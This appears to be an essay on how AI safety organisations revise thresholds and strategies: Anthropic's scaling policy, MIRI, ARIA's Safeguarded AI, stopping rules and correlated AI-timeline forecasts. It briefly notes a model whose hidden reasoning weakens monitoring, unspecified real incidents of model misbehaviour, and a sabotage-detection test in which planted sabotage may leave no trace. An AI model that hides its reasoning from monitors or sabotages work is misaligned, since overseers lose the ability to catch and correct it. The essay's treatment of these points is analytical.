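Anthropic revises its policy often. Version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April and Version 3.4 (2026) on 8 July, a week before the date of the models METR thinks may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists new thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated research.

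Some revision is necessary, since nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for AI agents that run experiments. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the newer definitions replace simple statements with more specific detail. But a company that writes its own thresholds can move them just as they become inconvenient, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding an obligation. Anthropic could make the difference visible by reporting against both the old and new thresholds for a year or so.

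The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed along with the thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, crossing the research threshold commits it to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. It was already pursuing most of them, so admitting in November that it had crossed the threshold by itself obliged the company to do very little. This lighter obligation may have made the admission easier, as the argument about incentives would predict.

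Anthropic has since gone further voluntarily. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). The 14-day rule avoids many of the problems with thresholds because it applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to decide whether a particular one has doubled the pace of research. But the wait ends after 14 days whatever the company has learned by then, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

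## When organisations change course

Anthropic rewrote its thresholds while keeping its general strategy of building advanced AI carefully. Other organisations have had to give up their strategies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is the best case to study, because it has published its plans for more than a decade and reversed them several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, on the theory that greater intelligence brings greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided the theory was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe.

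An organisation may change course because it expects AI earlier or later than it did before, because the problem looks harder or easier than it did, because of its own results, or because politics or other groups have changed. The table shows which of these reasons MIRI gave for each change since 2013.

| Change | Timeline | Difficulty | Results | Politics and other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
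| 2013: from outreach to mathematics | – | – | Earlier goals largely met | Universities doing similar outreach |
| 2017: new research directions | More weight on AGI before 2035 | – | – | Fewer new AI developers likely to matter |
| 2018: research private by default | – | – | Staff thought more freely in private | Money less scarce, others doing outreach |
| 2020: main programme abandoned | No new forecast | One possible cause of failure | Progress too slow | – |
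| 2024: policy and communications first | Shorter for some staff | Less hope of a technical solution in time | Little progress | Public and politicians more receptive |

### From cheap workshops to private research

MIRI (2013) explained that it cut back its public outreach partly because groups at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up the subject with prestige it could not match. It moved to the mathematics of safe AI, where it thought it had an advantage and where mathematicians could contribute whether or not they shared its worries. Before hiring anyone, it tested the idea cheaply with workshops of four to eight people that cost about $5,000 each.

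In 2017, timelines became a reason for MIRI to change course. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that staff had come to think AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any new conceptual breakthrough. If AGI was closer, it would probably look more like existing machine learning, and the companies already working on it would matter more. MIRI began some private exploratory research and planned to reassess it that autumn based on the projects' progress.

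MIRI also published forecasts of its own research progress. Nate Soares, then its executive director, predicted progress in five areas each year on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Five of his ten predictions for 2015 and 2016 were exactly right, and the average error across all ten was one point. For 2016, repeating each area's 2015 score would have given an average error of 0.4 points, compared with 1.2 for his predictions. He twice predicted a 3 for research on making AI tolerate its designers' errors, and it twice scored a 1. Ten self-graded scores are limited evidence, but they suggest that MIRI's leaders found it hard to foresee where they would make progress. According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant then took over the forecasting. The 2017 forecasts covered only public research, so they left out the private work that became MIRI's main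 focus.

In November 2018, *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. The research aimed at "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Soares thought that such insights might also help people build more capable AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones would. Researchers had been holding back from ideas they might not be able to share safely, and reported thinking more freely when their discussions were private. MIRI was also in a hurry, and writing for outsiders took time.

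Soares acknowledged that privacy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, reduce the scientific feedback it received, and give donors less evidence of whether its work deserved support. He expected most of these drawbacks to occur in full but still thought that privacy would speed up the research. The programme had momentum, and he wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

### Giving up because of a deadline

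In December, MIRI (2020) reported that its programme to find new foundations for AI, which would be easier to understand and direct than today's machine learning, had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main work. A year earlier, MIRI had described its progress as steady, though it was disappointed with the concrete results.

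MIRI stopped partly because the work was going slowly. Soares argued that the field works under a deadline, so a group progressing too slowly should switch to something with a real chance of influencing the first AGI systems. MIRI had changed its estimate of how much it could finish before AGI arrived, but it gave no new forecast of when that would be.

The argument is sound, but it depends on the alternative as well as the deadline. Suppose the present programme needs n more years and has a chance q of working, while the best alternative needs m years and has a chance r. If the yearly chance of AGI is a constant h, switching is better when:

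(1 − h)^(n − m) < r / q

In an invented example, the old programme needs 15 years and has a 60% chance of working, while the new one needs five years and has a 20% chance. Switching is then better if h, the annual chance that AGI arrives, is above about 10%. If the new programme has only a 5% chance of working, h has to be above 22%. MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI in a 2023 poll, which corresponds to about 7% a year, so on these figures even a fairly short timeline would favour carrying on with the old programme.

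MIRI was still searching for an alternative, and it was pessimistic about nearly everything other groups were trying. A search can still be worth more than a doomed project, but an organisation could then use the same argument to abandon each new project. Every replacement starts with less time left and no results, so it will look slow too. An organisation that reasons this way should estimate how long the search will take and include that time in m.

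Soares was also unsure why the programme had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the subject might be very hard, or the theory might be wrong. Poor execution would be a reason to try again with different people or methods, whereas a flawed theory would be a reason to drop the approach. If the subject was very hard, other technical work on alignment would probably be slow too. A few MIRI staff tried to rescue the research, others began new experiments, and some left.

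Outsiders could not help MIRI decide whether to change course, because they had not seen the work. They also could not learn much from the failure, so another group might spend years on the same idea without knowing that MIRI had tried it. It is impossible to tell whether privacy sped up the research, as Soares had hoped, or cut it off from criticism that would have exposed a mistake sooner, because the only public evidence was the changing opinion of the people in charge.

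Those people admitted failure even though donors could hardly have contradicted them if they had kept reporting steady progress. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, saying it would make its case once its plans were more solid. It could afford to wait because it had already received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. Such concentrated funding makes private research possible, but it leaves very few people to decide whether the research continues.

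The failure cost much more than an unsuccessful workshop would have in 2013. MIRI spent $1.75 million in 2016 and more than $7.4 million in 2020, although some of the increase came from moving staff during the pandemic.

### From research to advocacy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while supporting some research on a smaller scale and debating with other researchers. *MIRI's 2024 end of year update* (2024) explains that large gifts in 2020 and 2021, together with these reduced ambitions, meant it did not need a fundraiser. MIRI's spending fell in 2022 but still came to $5.4 million.

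The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) changed strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Policy and communications would now probably take priority over research, and the main goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and MIRI had even less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. MIRI had already been very pessimistic about alignment in 2020, but the political situation had changed since then. Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in *TIME* magazine for a worldwide moratorium had a better reception than MIRI expected, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

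MIRI thought its new plan very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. One colleague dissented in the announcement itself, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage and that technical evidence for regulators was scarcer than public argument. Readers worried that MIRI would now need people it had hired for mathematics to do politics. MIRI dealt with this largely by building new teams. By late 2025 it had about seven people in communications and a technical governance team that had drafted an international agreement.

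MIRI (2025) reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, became a bestseller, and that several members of Congress told MIRI it had influenced their thinking. MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's effect and planned to hire someone to measure which arguments work. The new work is public, unlike the research of 2018, but its success is still hard to judge. In the discussion of *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser* (2025), MIRI staff said they wanted to be free to try many odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one exhaustively. That is a reasonable way to look for rare successes, but it means that a run of failures would be little evidence of whether the strategy was good or bad.

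MIRI's 2025 fundraiser gave donors a chance to judge its change of course. MIRI wanted two years' expenses in reserve, or $16 million at its projected budget, and expected to have $10 million, so it set a goal of $6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from a single fund. The total was 57% of the goal but still the most MIRI had raised in any fundraiser. Returning donors gave 62% of the unmatched money, which suggests that many old supporters had accepted the new strategy. The shortfall is weak evidence against the strategy, because MIRI had not run a fundraiser for six years and a slump in cryptocurrency had hurt some of its usual donors.

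The fundraiser's result soon mattered much less, because an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These two gifts came to nearly four times what the fundraiser raised, and together with it they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and published a memo collecting evidence that China is willing to discuss AI governance. It has enough money to continue for several years, so it is unlikely to run out before it knows whether the strategy is working.

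### When faster AI removes the reason for the work

MIRI gave up its programme because it expected to finish too late. The British research agency ARIA changed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, because it expected AI companies to do part of the work anyway.

The programme's original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks mathematically that another AI will stay within agreed safety limits. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, divided the work into three parts:

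- **Scaffolding:** a language for describing real systems such as power grids, and software for checking proofs about them.
- **Machine learning:** advanced AI adapted to write those descriptions, find the proofs and train controllers that pass the checks.
- **Applications:** a working use of the method in at least one industry.

ARIA planned to fund the theory first, then small projects to find out what industries needed, then the machine learning, and finally the full software. Dalrymple had originally put the applications last, but moved them up after feedback. By the end, the programme was meant to show AI beating existing operations on both performance and robustness, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. From the start, he wanted a single institution to do the machine learning work. A later version of his plan still expected to fund that work as one award, but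 replaced its formal subdivisions with four technical objectives.

ARIA never made that award. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed for the main phase. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains how this happened. Four or five leading models in a row had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon exist anyway, and that it would probably choose no winner. When he mentioned this to a colleague, the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could.

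The decision looks right, and stopping before the award saved ARIA from breaking a contract. But it depended on a chance remark, and it came after applicants had presumably done most of the work on their bids. A scheduled review before the competition opened might have caught the problem earlier.

In May 2026, a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, replaced Dalrymple's. Nora Ammann had by then taken over as director, with Dalrymple staying on as an adviser. She writes in the plan that the agency moved the £18 million for machine learning into the scaffolding, now called tooling. She gives a second, political reason for changing the programme: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The original plan needed such agreement to reduce the risk from AI worldwide. The new one aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with software that people can prove is secure.

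ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency also dropped its planned call for larger projects in fields such as energy. It had started from the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which it now considers false. Smaller projects already under way would run to their scheduled end, a good way to limit the damage to people who had relied on the old plan. The new plan's weakness is that it defines success more loosely, as producing "credible proof points" by the end of 2027, and ARIA intends to keep updating what counts as ambitious. That may be sensible when AI is changing so fast, but it will make a disappointing result harder to recognise.

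Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed course. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team made this shift over the past year, for all four kinds of reason except politics. Its main aim had been to explain completely how neural networks work, which proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were going well. The need for safety research had also become urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved in real incidents.

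These incidents give the team a steady supply of cases where its methods can visibly fail, which MIRI lacked. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose team had also given up on fully reverse-engineering models and begun to measure its progress by practical tests.

Each team's decision makes sense, but together these decisions leave the field with less of the slow research that would matter if transformative AI took another 15 years. Lindsey still includes some basic science in the team's plans. A funder that wants to hedge against long timelines may now have to pay for more slow research outside the companies, since their teams have good reasons to drop it. Even an 18-month project begun this December would finish in mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then.

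### Writing the stopping rule first

An organisation is more likely to notice that a programme has failed if it wrote down beforehand what would count as failure. MIRI set a review date in 2017 but did not say publicly what result would make it stop. Soares wrote in 2018 that staff had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress. If MIRI had shown those ideas to two or three outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, the outsiders could have checked the programme each year without publishing its contents, much as METR read Anthropic's unpublished risk report.

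Tidewater could have written a rule like this in January 2027, when it set its target for the sabotage test:

| What changes | Observation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | The 50% date for the year-long-project milestone is less than 18 months away | Give up on adoption by every company and help one to check its agents' work by hand |
| Difficulty | More than half of planted acts of sabotage leave no trace that experts can find | Stop building the test and look for another method |
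| Results | The engineers meet fewer than two of their first four six-month targets | Outside reviewers decide whether to close the project |
| Politics | No company has allowed tests on an unreleased model by June 2028 | Move staff to campaigning for a legal right of access |

Any such rule will sometimes stop good work. Suppose a sound project has a 60% chance of meeting each six-month target and a hopeless one has a 20% chance. Stopping after two misses in the first year would end 64% of hopeless projects and 16% of sound ones. The rule in the table, applied after two years, would end 82% of hopeless projects and 18% of sound ones. Waiting the extra year stops many more hopeless projects with little added risk to sound ones, but a year is a large share of the time left if transformative AI may be only three years away. Tidewater should choose between the two rules using its own timeline.

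The rule should also name the best alternative use of the staff and money, since the case for stopping depends on it. It should set aside enough to end the project properly, including paying someone to write up what went wrong, at least for other safety researchers who can keep it private. Someone other than the project's leader should apply the rule. OpenAI ended its Superalignment team three years before the team's deadline, so a rule should also say who takes over the goal if the team is disbanded before the problem is solved.

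No list of observations will cover everything. A rule ARIA wrote in 2024 might easily have left out the possibility that ordinary commercial models would do the programme's work. Tidewater can allow for this by asking at every review, and before every large payment, whether it would start the same project today.

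## Shared sources, incentives and public credibility

Under Tidewater's stopping rule, its staff change plans if their 50% date for the year-long-project milestone comes within 18 months. They can't work out that date alone, so they would probably look at METR's measurements, the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the views of a few well-known writers. If, in the same month, all of these pointed to earlier dates, the staff might mistake one reason to change course for several.

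In November 2026, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier, and other commentators argued over the same figure. A mistake in Anthropic's data could have misled all of them.

### How many opinions there are

Clarke (2022) suspected, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that everything people in the field knew about timelines might come from about ten people. Someone who keeps hearing the same date can become too sure of it if they don't notice that the speakers are repeating one another. A reader replied with an example from about 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI would soon reach a certain capability. The reader asked them why and traced the belief through several layers of "smart people" to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right, but the others had added nothing to his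 forecast.

Another reader suggested learning from someone else's forecast by multiplying one's own odds by theirs. Suppose Tidewater's director starts at even odds that the milestone will arrive by 2029, and three people each give it 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If the three reached their views separately, the director's odds become 27 to 1, or 96%, but if two of them were repeating the third, the director should end up at only 75%.

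In *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), Clarke and McCaffary asked forum users whose views on timelines they relied on most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, followed by Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky because their views rested on similar assumptions. The survey is old and its respondents were volunteers. Commenters also suspected that some respondents had named themselves because it sounds better than admitting they had borrowed their views.

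Most forecasters are neither fully independent nor copying each other. If they are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then averaging k of their forecasts is as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

| Forecasters | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
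| 40 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

A group of equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ is worth at most 1/ρ independent forecasters, however large the group is. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, explained why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

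*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, by Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), examines a quarterly American survey with an average of 38 forecasters. Compared with using a single forecaster, averaging a large group reduced the squared error by only about 20% for economic growth and 40% for inflation, and most of the improvement came from the first five forecasters. These reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.8 and 0.6 between forecasters' errors, so the 38 economists were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.6 on inflation.

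Nobody can calculate ρ for transformative AI, because there are no past arrivals to compare with the forecasts. But if it were 0.8, going from five forecasters to 40 would add almost nothing to the effective number of independent forecasters. Adding one equally accurate forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' would raise that number from 1.2 to 2.2, if the average gives that person enough weight. Someone who is just as accurate but uses different evidence is hard to find.

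Forecasters can also make it easier to tell how much of their forecast comes from other people. In the discussion of Forethought's essay on broad timelines, one participant said they gave probabilities close to their own independent view to avoid "deference cascades". Factoring in other people's opinions made this person's distribution slightly wider and its median later. Tidewater's staff could do the same by writing down their own dates before reading anyone else's.

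### Who pays for the evidence

Much of the evidence also depends on one funder, Coefficient Giving. It is giving Epoch AI $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. The grant will roughly triple Epoch's capacity. Coefficient Giving's staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, influenced Kokotajlo's estimates of coding uplift.

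The funder also produced some of the best-known research. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining a team at Open Philanthropy in 2019 that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Cotra's biological anchors report came from this work. Cotra has since moved to METR, and Carlsmith to Anthropic. People who now seem to speak for separate organisations may therefore have formed their views together.

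None of this shows that the money changed any result. Cotra's report put transformative AI around 2050, and a report meant to alarm donors would probably have given an earlier date. A more likely problem is that a funder supports groups whose methods it already finds sensible, so groups with different methods never start and the funded groups all make the same mistakes.

Even so, planners would be worse off without these groups, because they would have to rely more on companies that judge whether they have met their own targets. Epoch AI, for example, tests models itself, so planners do not have to rely on a company's own scores. Its data are also useful to people who disagree with its funder about timelines. A second large funder with different views would reduce the dependence on Coefficient Giving while keeping these benefits.

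### Why people close to AI expect it sooner

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed American adults and its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of these staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

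One explanation is selection, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to join a company that builds it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money, because Dario Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. Hiring for commitment to the company's mission probably also favours people who think AI will soon matter a great deal.

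Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. The odds that a staff member expects such a discovery are 91 to 9, and the odds for a member of the public are 39 to 61. The ratio of these odds is about 16, so people who expect the discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to be among the staff who responded.

The other explanation for the gap is experience with AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less. The survey's researchers favour this explanation, according to Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, and both linked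 greater automation of their own work to higher unemployment. But people who agree about what AI can do now could still choose jobs based on what they expect next, so selection probably explains part of the gap.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Park notes that the 1,334 staff responses were unweighted, and Nolan puts the company's headcount at more than 5,000 in November, so most employees probably did not take part. Between 12% and 21% of the public, depending on the question, chose "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Counting these as not expecting the discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. But the figure had risen to 44% when the pollster repeated the question in September.

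Insiders have not always expected AI sooner than the public. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on American opinion from around 2018, reports that the public expected such AI earlier than surveyed AI researchers did. Anthropic could learn more about why its staff expect AI early by asking new employees the same questions before they start and again a year later. If most of them already expect a Nobel-level discovery on their first day, selection is the main reason.

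Employees' beliefs and financial interests can bias safety decisions as well as forecasts. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February judgement that its model could not easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Employees who joined because they expect rapid progress might overrate the model, while those who own shares might prefer an answer that brings no new restrictions, and there is no reason to think these biases cancel out.

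A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares in the company. The commenter thought that people who help judge whether an AI is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they conclude that training must stop. Nonprofits are tempted instead to forecast that danger is near, because donors then give more quickly. There is little evidence that this affects published forecasts. The AI Futures Project, for example, lengthened its timelines repeatedly during 2025 and paid a critic who had found errors in its model.

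### Forecasts that change what they predict

A warning can become inaccurate if it prompts people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching a dangerous capability by 2030 if nobody intervenes, and the chance that governments prevent this equals whatever probability forecasters publish. If they publish 60%, the true chance falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.6), or 24%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 37.5%, the solution to p = 0.6 × (1 − p).

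Publishing a forecast can also make it more likely to come true. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of being reached without any publicity, and publication starts a race that raises that chance by a quarter of the published figure. A published forecast of 40% would then be correct, because 0.3 + (0.25 × 0.4) = 0.4. Real responses are much less regular than this, and nobody knows which of the two effects is larger.

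The AI Futures Project deals with the first effect by assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If people heed its warning and slow AI down, the forecast is not proved wrong, but nobody can check whether it was right. The second effect remains, because how fast AI can develop depends on how much money and computing power a race attracts.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that warnings have mostly sped AI up. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who announced imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He and the writer Casey Mock, whom he quotes, point to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who turned to OpenAI when Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human control. Marcus suggests that Hegseth's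 aggressiveness came "perhaps in part" from the hype, but he offers no direct evidence. Hegseth could have wanted the technology because it was useful, or because the companies advertised it.

Anthropic's history is better evidence that fear of AI can add to a race. Nolan reports that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. They then built one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Anthropic says it wants companies to compete on safety, which it calls a "race to the top". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

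Warnings have also produced pressure to slow down. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the company's short voluntary delays. The protest may not have influenced that decision, which also followed METR's estimate and Anthropic's admission that it had crossed its own threshold.

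### Whether failed warnings discredit the field

Marcus also fears that people who have heard too many false alarms will ignore the warning when AGI really is close. Mock goes further and calls the predictions of those who warn about AI "nearly without exception, wrong". That is too harsh on their capability forecasts. In 2025 Marcus dismissed timelines of two to three years and saw no sign that AI could outcompete human scientists except in menial work, but progress since then has made that view outdated. Mock is more justified in complaining that forecasters treat politicians as sensible and predictable. *AI 2027* was much more accurate about revenue and coding than about public concern or the Chinese government.

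The main reply is that honest probabilities are not false alarms. A commenter on Grace's *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* defines crying wolf as announcing an attack that the speaker does not believe is happening. People who report their true beliefs can let others judge how often they are right.

How much credibility a forecast loses when it misses depends on the probability readers think it gave. Scott Alexander suggested treating *AI 2027* as faster than about 80% of the possibilities, which leaves roughly a 20% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027. If superintelligence does not arrive by then, a reader who had trusted that forecast and a sceptic's 2% equally should still give the forecast 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98), or about 45% of their trust. If the reader had taken the title as a 95% prediction, the share would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.98), or about 5%. Some newspapers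 did read it as a firm prediction, so the authors, who kept the title although their median estimates were later, could lose most of their credibility over a claim they never made.

Alexander makes a second argument in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. When a danger grows gradually, sensible people start warning before it arrives, so some early warnings are bound to look wrong. He admits that repeated false alarms about an American president's mental decline led him to think the question was settled. He sees the same mistake in the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for AI somewhat larger than any that then existed. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in the argument. It is still sound, because the harmlessness of earlier models is weak evidence that a stronger one will be harmless.

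People may stop listening to warnings even if each one was worth giving. Another commenter on Grace's post imagines a shepherd for whom a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as an alarm, and neighbours for whom it is only 10 times as bad. The shepherd should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but the neighbours should come only if it is above 10%. If the shepherd sounds 20 alarms at 5% each, there is a 36% chance that every one is false (0.95²⁰). After that many false alarms, the neighbours may stay at home even when a wolf is in sight.

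Safety organisations often think action is justified at a lower probability of catastrophe than most politicians do, because they expect the catastrophe to be worse or the downsides of caution to be smaller. They can match their requests to the probability. At a 5% chance of disaster this year, it makes more sense to ask a minister for compulsory testing than for a halt to AI development. If the disaster does not happen, the minister will have paid only for some tests and will have less reason to feel deceived.

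Both sides of this debate rely on analogies and anecdotes, with very little data on whether a missed AI forecast makes people trust later warnings less. The end of 2027 is a good opportunity to collect more. Pollsters could ask the same few thousand people, both now and in early 2028, how much they trust AI forecasters and what they think *AI 2027* predicted.
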